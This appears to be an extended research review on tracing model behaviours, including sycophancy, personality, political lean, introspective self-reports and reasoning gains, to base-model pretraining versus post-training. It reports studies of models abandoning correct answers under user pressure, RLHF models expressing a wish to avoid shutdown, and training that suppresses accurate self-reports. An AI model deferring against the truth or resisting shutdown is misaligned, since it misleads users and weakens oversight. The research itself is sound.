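These rates are slightly too high, because the totals omit questions on which the cue moved the model to a third answer. For the OLMo 2 base model, the paper gives a rate of 5.3% with those questions included.

The gap between the base and chat models is smaller when measured by rate than by count, but it remains. The Mistral base model flipped on 1.7% as many questions as its chat version, but its flip rate was about 13% of the chat version's. For OLMo 2, the base model's count was 3.9% of the chat version's and its rate was about 12%.

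The four base models also may not have been answering the questions at all. When the cue was a user's suggestion, the Llama base model qualified on only 159 questions from MMLU, the knowledge test, while the chat model qualified on 971. Their accuracy on MMLU differs far less than that. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports 64% for the same base model and 67% for its chat version. Its prompts ended with "Answer:", so the next token was naturally a letter. The prompt format therefore probably explains much of the shortfall in the five-family comparison.

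The Hindsight Neglect results are even more suspicious. The Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo base models all had no flips and resisted on 81 questions. Four different models are unlikely to have known the same number of answers. A simpler explanation is that all four gave the same letter every time, regardless of the cue, and that letter was correct on 81 questions. The totals can't confirm this, but counting how often each base model chose each letter would test it.

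The OLMo 2 base model had no qualifying questions for one cue, a misleading argument in the prompt, so its zero flips there are not evidence of resistance.

The Qwen2.5 base model qualified on 10,248 questions, over two and a half times as many as any other base model. It may look exceptional because it was the only base model that usually did the task. More than a third of its flips (2,091) came from the fake earlier turn, whose wrong answer it repeated on 95% of qualifying questions. A program that continues text could do that without deferring to anyone, so these flips may not be sycophancy. When the user suggested an answer, the Qwen2.5 base model flipped on 25% of qualifying questions and the chat model on 13%.

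### Looking for the bias in the base models' activity

A base model might register a cue without acting on it. To test this, the researchers first looked for a pattern in the chat models. They averaged a chat model's internal activity over the prompts where it flipped and over those where it resisted, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. They then scored prompts from held-out questions by how far the activity lay along that direction.

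The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the chat models averaged 0.69 to 0.82. Subtracting the direction from a chat model's activity restored 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, compared with under 5% for a random direction, so the direction has some effect on the answer.

Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so the researchers used the chat model's labels instead. They gave the base model the same prompts, grouped the prompts by whether the chat model had flipped or resisted, and learned a new direction from the base model's activity. If that direction could separate the two groups, the base model's activity contained some information about which prompts would lead its chat version to follow the cue.

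However, the chat model may flip mainly on hard questions, and the base model's activity may reflect difficulty. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the neutral prompts, keeping the same labels. Whatever the probe could detect without a cue had to come from the question itself. These are the averages for the four families other than Qwen:

| Cue | Chat model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
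|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

For most cues, the base models' activity contained almost no information beyond the content of the question. But when the cue was the user's suggestion, the base models scored 0.70, well above the control. The evidence that post-training created the bias is therefore weakest for the one cue that is sycophancy in the usual sense.

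The paper describes the chat models' signal as three to five times larger than the base models', but it measures the chat models against random directions and the base models against the neutral prompts. Question difficulty may also account for part of the chat models' score, in which case the true ratio is smaller.

Borrowed labels can also show only whether a base model distinguishes the questions on which its chat version gives way, and the base model might give way on different ones. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that this is common. It measured how strongly pressure affected answers to each of 240 moral questions in models that went through instruction tuning and DPO. In the six finished models it compared most closely, using the base model's pattern to predict which questions would be most affected reduced the error by at most 15%, after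 allowing for how the base model behaved without pressure. Using the pattern from the checkpoint after DPO reduced the error by 85% to 98%.

The five-family paper also followed OLMo 2 through post-training. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning, when the direction already closely resembled the finished model's. These results are consistent with instruction tuning creating the bias, but instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer in the chat format, so the rise could have the same cause as the shortage of qualifying questions. A fine-tuning experiment in a separate paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, supports the second explanation, because about 200 ordinary assistant examples were enough to make the Llama 3.1 base model follow cues in the chat template.

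### Separating firmness from influence

Even a fair flip rate mixes two things, as Yao and colleagues explain. One is the model's lead, which is how strongly it favours its own answer before anyone suggests another:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

The other is the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can flip only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, while its chat version has a lead of 6 and the same suggestion pushes it by 4. Only the base model flips, although the suggestion influences the chat model more.

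Yao and colleagues measured both in 13 checkpoints from the Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lines. Post-training made the typical lead two to 20 times larger. Every base model shifted towards the suggested option, and base models already responded more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong.

Some of that movement has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, the professor's or the user's own opinion added only about one logit to that effect, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. The effect of mentioning a letter may also help explain why OpenAI's base models seemed neutral. In Perez and colleagues' questions, the user expresses a view without naming a letter, so a model can't agree just by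 repeating one.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found the mechanism for following a stated opinion in the Llama 3.1 base model. Post-training amplified the components that carry the opinion but barely changed those that retrieve the answer.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. The objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", gave no reason and named no alternative. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did, even at the same lead. Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving way to an objection comes from post-training.

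Huang and Cai's results make the second half of that conclusion less secure. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, and wrote the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same one. They also included a neutral reply as a control, because models may change an answer after any reply. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed the supplied answer 46% of the time after a neutral reply, and without the control all of those changes would have looked like sycophancy.

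In most model families, models gave in to users even before post-training, which could increase or reduce the effect. Yao and colleagues' models defended factual answers they had chosen correctly, while Huang and Cai's often had to defend moral verdicts they would not have chosen. Because the two studies tested different things, it is too early to say that base models in general stand firm when a user objects.

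The effect of instruction tuning on sycophancy can also depend on model size. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 models from six families. They compared each base model with its chat version only on questions where both had favoured the right answer, so that both were judged on the same questions. Instruction tuning could make small models easier to sway, but it usually made large ones harder. A comparison that takes one size from each family could miss this reversal, however many families it includes.

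### How many families a general claim needs

One family is enough to show that something can happen, or to refute a claim that it never does, but a claim about most families needs more. Suppose a coin toss decided, for each family, whether the base or the chat model was more sycophantic. All five families in a study would then agree about 6% of the time, and at least four would agree about 38% of the time. So a result of four against one, as with the seven cues, is weak evidence about families in general, even if the effect within each of the four is large and certain. Six families that all agree would be fairly good evidence, since chance would produce that about 3% of the time. With one exception, it would take nine families to reach a similar level (4%).

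A claim about every family is much harder to support. If 45% of all families were exceptions, a random sample of five would contain no exceptions about one time in 20. With 30 families and no exceptions, the true share of exceptions could still be nearly 10%.

These calculations assume that the families are independent, which is seldom true. Yao and colleagues' five lines include only four base models, because Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1. The post-training recipes also overlap, because OLMo 2's developers adapted Tülu 3's. Researchers should count separately pretrained base models when testing a claim about pretraining, and separate recipes when testing one about post-training. Huang and Cai's 30 lines come from ten families, so they give fewer than 30 independent tests of pretraining.

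### What an exception can reveal

When model families give different results, researchers can look for a difference in training that would explain it. For example, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then had a user object to the answers. DPO raised the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave way from 12% to 32%, but in Tülu 3 the rate fell slightly.

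The preference data differed between the families. In much of Olmo 3's data, a large Qwen3 model wrote all the preferred responses and a small one wrote all the rejected responses. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training Olmo 3 on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on responses from the same two Qwen3 models, its rate more than doubled. Much of the difference between the families therefore probably comes from which models wrote the preference data, even though Olmo 3's data contained no obvious examples of sycophancy.

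Nobody has yet explained the Qwen2.5 result as well. One suggestion is that its base model had already learned from the output of earlier chat models. Huang and Cai's results give this mixed support. Olmo 3 began to give way to users' opinions much more when instruction data was added in mid-training, and its sycophancy score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. But Apertus's score stayed low until instruction tuning, even though its pretraining data also included instruction-style text.

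The other possibility is that Qwen2.5 differs mainly in that it can answer the questions in a format written for chat models. If so, it should behave more like other base models in a format that suits them all. Yao and colleagues' prompts partly test this, and the result is consistent with this explanation. "I think the answer is B" moved the Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8 logits and the Llama 3.1 models by 2 to 4.

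## Tracing personality, opinions and self-reports to a stage of training

Personality questionnaires and opinion polls have no right answers, unlike many tests of sycophancy, where a researcher can check whether a base model could already answer correctly. Base models are also hard to survey because they have learned to continue text by many different writers. Asked how well "I am talkative" describes it, a base model may answer once as a salesman and once as a shy teenager. The average of those answers describes a mixture of imagined people and may not reflect a trait of the model.

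### Telling a stable trait from noise

Suppose four models rate two statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). One statement, "I am quiet", is a reversed item, meaning that agreeing with it counts against extraversion, so the researcher subtracts its rating from 6 before averaging the two ratings.

| Model | "I am talkative" | "I am quiet" | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady extravert | 5 | 1 | 5 |
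| Always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Half extraverts, half introverts | 5 or 1 | 1 or 5 | 5 or 1, averaging 3 |
| Random answers | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | Averages 3 |

Three of the models average 3, the middle of the scale, though none of them is moderately extraverted. The reversed item identifies the model that always answers 4, because that model's answers describe it as both talkative and quiet. Repeating the questions identifies the mixed and random models, because their answers change.

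Researchers need to check whether ratings of related items are consistent to tell the mixed model from the random one. The mixed model's two ratings are consistent when the same imagined person gives both. If the researcher puts each statement in a fresh prompt, the model may answer one as an extravert and the other as an introvert, and its ratings will look random. Giving the same description of a person before each statement helps to prevent this.

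Psychologists often measure agreement between items with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and the variances are taken across respondents after flipping the scores on reversed items. For two items with equal variances and a correlation of r, the formula becomes 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.8 gives an alpha of 0.89, no correlation gives 0, and a correlation of −0.2 gives −0.5. Psychologists usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. A negative alpha means that items meant to correlate positively tend to correlate negatively, which can happen if a model favours high numbers in some prompts and low numbers in others, regardless of the statement.

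### Personality tests that only fine-tuned models passed

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, applied these checks to 18 models. They used two questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, that both measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To get many respondents from one model, they combined 50 short biographies, containing everyday details such as a favourite food, with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale, making 1,250 profiles. In each prompt, they instructed the model to match its answer to the biography, then gave it a single item. They counted the most probable rating as the model's answer.

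Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for the 62-billion-parameter base model PaLM. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of the same size, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on the reliability measures. The base model's scores were too inconsistent to describe a personality, so comparing its average agreeableness with Flan-PaLM's would not show how fine-tuning changed the trait.

The researchers also checked whether the two questionnaires agreed with each other. These are the average correlations between a model's scores for the same trait on both:

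| Model and size | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The correlation increased with size only in the fine-tuned models. Flan-PaLM's rose from 0.69 with 8 billion parameters to 0.90 with 540 billion, while the correlation for the Llama 2 base models stayed at about zero. The study included only one PaLM base model, with 62 billion parameters, so the evidence about the size of base models comes mainly from Llama 2.

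Scores can also agree with each other without measuring the intended trait, so Serapio-García and colleagues compared them with 11 other tests. Openness correlates positively with creativity in people, and it did in the Flan-PaLM models too, but the correlation was negative in the PaLM base model. Agreeableness was an exception to the general pattern, because its expected link with low aggression in the PaLM family depended more on model size than on fine-tuning.

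A chat model can score high on reliability without having one personality of its own. The differences between profiles came from the prompts, so a model got a high alpha by playing 1,250 slightly different people consistently. A model that gave identical answers to every profile would have a perfectly stable personality, but its alpha would be undefined because its scores would not vary. The same weights could also produce an introvert or an extravert, depending on the prompt. In a further experiment, prompts asked for nine different levels of a trait, and the average rank correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 fine-tuned models tested.

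Every prompt was an instruction, and a base model may ignore the biography or the question in such a prompt, so the base models' low scores don't prove that pretraining gave them no consistent characters to draw on. A fairer test would present the biography and the answers as one document, such as an interview, and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

### Looking for the assistant in a base model

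If a base model can write as many different people, the assistant may be adapted from some of them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for its precursors in models' internal activity. They had three chat models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activity for each role. In all three models, the roles varied most along a line from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles like reviewer and analyst. The models' ordinary assistant persona lay near the analyst end.

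The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis:

axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity across the other roles

Adding this direction to a chat model's activity makes it act more like the assistant, and subtracting it makes it more likely to claim another identity. To see what the direction represented before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and added it to the matching base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each strength of the added direction.

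Adding the direction made both base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often describe a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The Gemma model mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, while the Llama model mentioned fewer traits linked to openness.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters already represented in the base model, and that post-training later adds features such as being an AI. The experiment supports the inheritance claim, because a direction learned from the chat model had a meaningful effect on the base model, which had no chat training. It doesn't show how often the base model would adopt such a character unprompted. It also can't show whether the character came only from human writing, since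 pretraining text may include conversations with earlier assistants.

A second result is that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in Gemma's base and chat models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model was processing role-play that the chat model had written. The base model could evidently tell those characters apart, which is easier than producing them consistently.

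Post-training ties chat models only loosely to the assistant persona. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked whether AI is self-aware. A questionnaire whose items are given separately measures the persona a model starts with, so it may not predict the model's behaviour late in such a conversation.

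### Whose opinions a model seems to share

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of each group that chose that answer. Many of the answers form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so their measure counts how far apart two sets of answers are:

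alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. The distance is the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Identical answers score 1, and answers at opposite ends score 0. These are some of the averages:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
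| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderate and lower-income groups, while the opinions of OpenAI's later fine-tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthier groups. AI21 Labs' fine-tuned model stayed much like the base models, so fine-tuning on human feedback did not always have this effect. As in other comparisons of these two OpenAI models, both the pretraining and the fine-tuning differed.

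Overall, text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of liberals, but davinci's were closer still. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while liberals disagree among themselves. The group it matched best also varied by topic, and on religion it was closest to conservatives.

Evenly spread answers are a simpler explanation for the base models' apparent moderation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that base models' answers are almost evenly spread once the order of the options is averaged out, and they showed that an even spread is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose moderates split 55 to 45 on a two-option question and conservatives split 80 to 20. A model that picks at random has an alignment of 0.95 with the moderates and 0.70 with the conservatives. In the Pew surveys, moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics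 were the groups in their categories whose answers came closest to random.

Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when the answer options were reordered. This can detect a preference for one position, but not random answering, because random answers are just as random in any order. A better control is an artificial respondent that answers at random. If a base model is no closer to a group than that respondent is, its score is not evidence of a shared opinion.

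### Why base models score near the political centre

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) included such a control. It gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Each model took each test ten times. The chat models scored left of centre on most tests. On the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10 on each axis, they averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. The base models scored near the centre, and their results on the main tests were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers.

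Several other measurements suggest that the base models often had no clear answer to score:

| | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers | 11% | 42% |
| Typical variation between retakes | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| Agreement between automatic and human scoring | 93% | 56% |

A second language model decided which option each response meant, and it agreed with a human reader on only 56% of the responses, so many of the recorded "opinions" may come from the scoring. Rozado therefore calls the base-model results inconclusive, and leaves open the possibility that pretraining creates a left-leaning tendency that appears only once a model can answer coherently.

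*The Political Preferences of LLMs* also distinguishes centrists who consistently hold moderate views from those who hold views from both sides that cancel out. Rozado trained a model to be the first kind, and thinks the base models were more like the second. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), political tests again put base models near the centre, but three other methods found a very mild left lean, which supports the suspicion that the tests missed something.

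In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The base model expressed opposing views. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but continued an opening about abortion access with an argument that access should be a right. It wrote about the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal American Civil Liberties Union in each organisation's own voice. The chat model described the subject neutrally or listed arguments on each side.

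These base-model completions were coherent, though averaging them could still give a score near the centre. The chat model instead showed balance within each answer. Tam suggests that forced-choice tests find a left lean in chat models partly because the tests don't allow balanced answers. Researchers should therefore compare open-ended answers as well as test scores, and report their spread as well as their average.

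Tam also projected both models' internal activity onto a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The standard deviation of the resulting scores fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the chat model. However, Tam had found the direction in the chat model, and notes that the base model's scores on it can't be read as left or right. The chat model's scores averaged slightly on the Republican side although its text was neutral, so the direction did not predict the political slant of the answers even in the chat model.

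### Following political stances through Olmo 3

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, questioned models repeatedly to look for weak political leanings that random variation in the answers could hide. They took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and wrote each in six ways, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning. With 12 prompts and 30 samples of each combination, every model gave up to 2,160 answers per statement. The stance scores for eight policy areas run from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour), and a model whose stance keeps changing scores near zero.

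In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stances had the same direction in the base model as after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For example, they favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed restrictions on migration. The base model's stances were weaker, and in two of the eight areas they did not differ significantly from zero. This evidence that pretraining contributes to the stances is stronger than the contrary evidence from a centrist score on one test.

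Post-training can raise a model's measured stance without strengthening its opinions, because more of its answers become coherent. If a base model's incoherent answers are random, its measured stance is its lean multiplied by the share of answers that express it. A model with a lean of 0.6 that answers coherently 30% of the time would score 0.18. If fine-tuning raised that share to 90% and left the lean unchanged, the score would rise to 0.54. Researchers need to measure how many answers are coherent before calling such a rise a change of opinion.

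Ceron and colleagues also classified samples of the training text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the instruction data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. Across the eight policy areas, stances in the pretraining text correlated with the base model's stances at 0.92, and stances in the instruction data correlated with the instruction-tuned model's stances at 0.96.

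Such high correlations between data and behaviour cannot identify which training stage is responsible. Each is calculated from only eight points, and the training datasets are very similar. The average correlation between the four pretraining collections in the study was 0.96, so a model would probably match a collection it had never been trained on almost as well as its own. Testing the cause would require changing the political content of one stage and keeping the others the same.

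### What models say about themselves

A model's statements about its own nature are harder to interpret than its opinions. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that more RLHF made Anthropic's models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. This links the statements to preference training, but the models might have learned to describe such a wish without having anything like one.

Claims to be conscious raise the same problem, and there is no agreed way to check them. Pretraining text contains many speakers who are conscious and don't want to die, so a base model can claim both things by continuing text in the voice of one of them. Post-training can train a chat model to make these claims or to deny them. A change in how often a model produces the sentence "I am conscious" is therefore evidence about its training, but little evidence about whether the claim is true.

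*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids part of this problem by asking a model about an internal state that the experimenter put there. Lindsey recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a direction that represents the concept. Lindsey then added this direction to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

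A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept, detected the injection before writing the word, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials. Adding the same directions did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards answering yes does not explain the result.

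Comparisons of these models with base models need to include false-positive rates, because a model that answers yes in 40% of trials with an injection hasn't detected anything if it also answers yes in 40% of trials without one. The Anthropic base models that Lindsey tested had fairly high false-positive rates, and none did better than chance overall. Some chat models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had many false positives, so post-training alone doesn't guarantee accurate reports.

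The result did not carry over to the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, one of the largest open models. None of 400 injection trials met Lindsey's criteria, and 80 control trials produced no false positives. Weak injections left the text coherent but did not bring out the concept, and strong ones produced repetitive nonsense. This attempt to repeat the experiment used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the weights, so it doesn't prove that Llama lacks the ability, but it is evidence against the idea that any large chat model will pass this test.

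A model may also register an injected concept without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its internal activity carried a clear signal of the injection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A model's failure to report an injection under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability to detect one.

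### Introspection after each stage of post-training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran the injection test on base models and on each stage of post-training. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. At one injection strength, its chat version detected 10.8% of injections and made no false claims. The chat model also made no false claims when the researchers removed the chat template, so the lack of a template is unlikely to explain the base model's errors.

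The OLMo 3.1 family, with 32 billion parameters, shows when the change happened. The base and instruction-tuned models made many false claims, and DPO was the first stage to bring them down to about zero while leaving some true detections. The researchers then trained small additions to the weights on 5,000 preference pairs to find out which part of DPO mattered. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points:

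| Model or extra training | Difference |
|---|---|
| Released instruction-tuned checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Released DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO added to the instruction-tuned model | +14.4 |
| DPO added directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| Instruction tuning on only the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The model learned to detect injected concepts only when it was trained on the contrast between better and worse responses; imitating good ones was not enough. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released checkpoints, because the researchers applied different training methods to the same starting model. Even so, the released DPO model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of injection trials.

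DPO might have made the model more sensitive, or it might only have made it less likely to say yes in general. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) favours the second explanation for a different test on the same OLMo stages. The test disturbed a model's activity while the model processed a sentence, by switching off random parts or adding random noise, and the model had to say whether a disturbance had occurred. After instruction tuning, the model already said yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO lowered the number of yes answers, including on control questions with no correct answer. The paper concludes that DPO raised the threshold for saying yes without reducing sensitivity.

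A higher threshold can't fully explain the injection results. In the standard model of detection, the evidence varies from trial to trial, an injection raises its average, and the language model answers yes when the evidence passes a threshold. If an injection raised the average by one standard deviation, a threshold that gave 42% false positives, the Gemma base model's rate, would give about 79% true detections. The base model had about 40%. Raising the threshold until false positives fell to 1% would leave about 9% true detections, much like a chat model. The base model's near-equal rates suggest that its answers contained almost no information about the injection. The two tests may disagree because noticing noise is easier than noticing a concept, or because the signal was present but did not affect the answer.

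Some training may also suppress accurate reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed the direction in the Gemma chat model's activity that produces refusals, and the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3%. The paper suggests that post-training teaches chat models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a chat model's denial that it is conscious, like a base model's claim that it is, may reflect what the training text made likely.

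Researchers still disagree about whether successful detection counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections, but questions whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity and report it. It also describes work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could tell that something was wrong but often guessed a common word when asked to name the concept. Fine-tuning can produce much better scores. A Qwen2.5 model trained for the task reached 95.5% detection with no false positives. But it may have learned a trick specific to the test, so its score can't show what ability ordinary post-training had given it.

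## Testing whether fine-tuning created reasoning or brought it out

When a chat model solves a problem that its base model got wrong, post-training may have taught it something new, or it may only have changed how often the model uses what it already knew. Researchers make three different claims about this, and each predicts something different about the base model:

| Claim | What should be true of the base model |
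|---|---|
| Post-training added an ability | It never solves certain problems, however often it tries and however the researcher asks |
| Post-training made an ability more reliable | It solves the same problems, but in a smaller share of attempts |
| Post-training taught the model when to use an ability | It solves them once something outside it signals when to take each kind of step |

The last two can both be true, since a model that learns when to check its work will also succeed more often. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can mark thousands of attempts.

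### Success in at least one of k attempts

One attempt per problem can't separate a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it 5% of the time. Researchers therefore sample many answers and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a test is the average over the problems. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is

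1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. A base model solves the easy ones in 30% of attempts and the hard ones in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy ones in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard ones.

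| k | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models usually caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 821 difficult mathematics problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data:

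| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones. In contrast, a distilled model, trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

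The evidence that reinforcement learning added little is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the 821 problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some trained models did as well as the base model. They also claim that the base model already contained all the trained model's reasoning, but this is based partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to only two problems.

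### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. In the AIME set, it did so for five of six, after they removed problems that were easy to guess. They also saw base models catch up on coding problems, where a program has to pass tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely.

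*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still attributes much of the base models' recovery to luck. The team counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had a small DeepSeek model judge the reasoning several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 problems are the better evidence, because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

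They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let a be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, b the chance that faulty reasoning does, and s the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average attempt succeeds with probability sa + (1 − s)b, and sound reasoning beats that average by

(1 − s)(a − b)

Training favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce a right answer. If a model's unsound reasoning happens to give right answers, training can strengthen that reasoning instead, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

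This result weakens the claim that base models can already do everything, but it comes from one pair of models and an imperfect judge. The trained model had little advantage on two easier tests and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Even when the base model finds no sound solution in 1,024 attempts, it may still be able to produce one, though very rarely.

### Problems with no successful attempt to learn from

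A common algorithm for this kind of training, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. The weight it gives to an attempt is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026) supports this account. In that paper, models learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts in which that action had succeeded. The number of groups needed could be calculated before training, and it held for different model sizes and learning rates.

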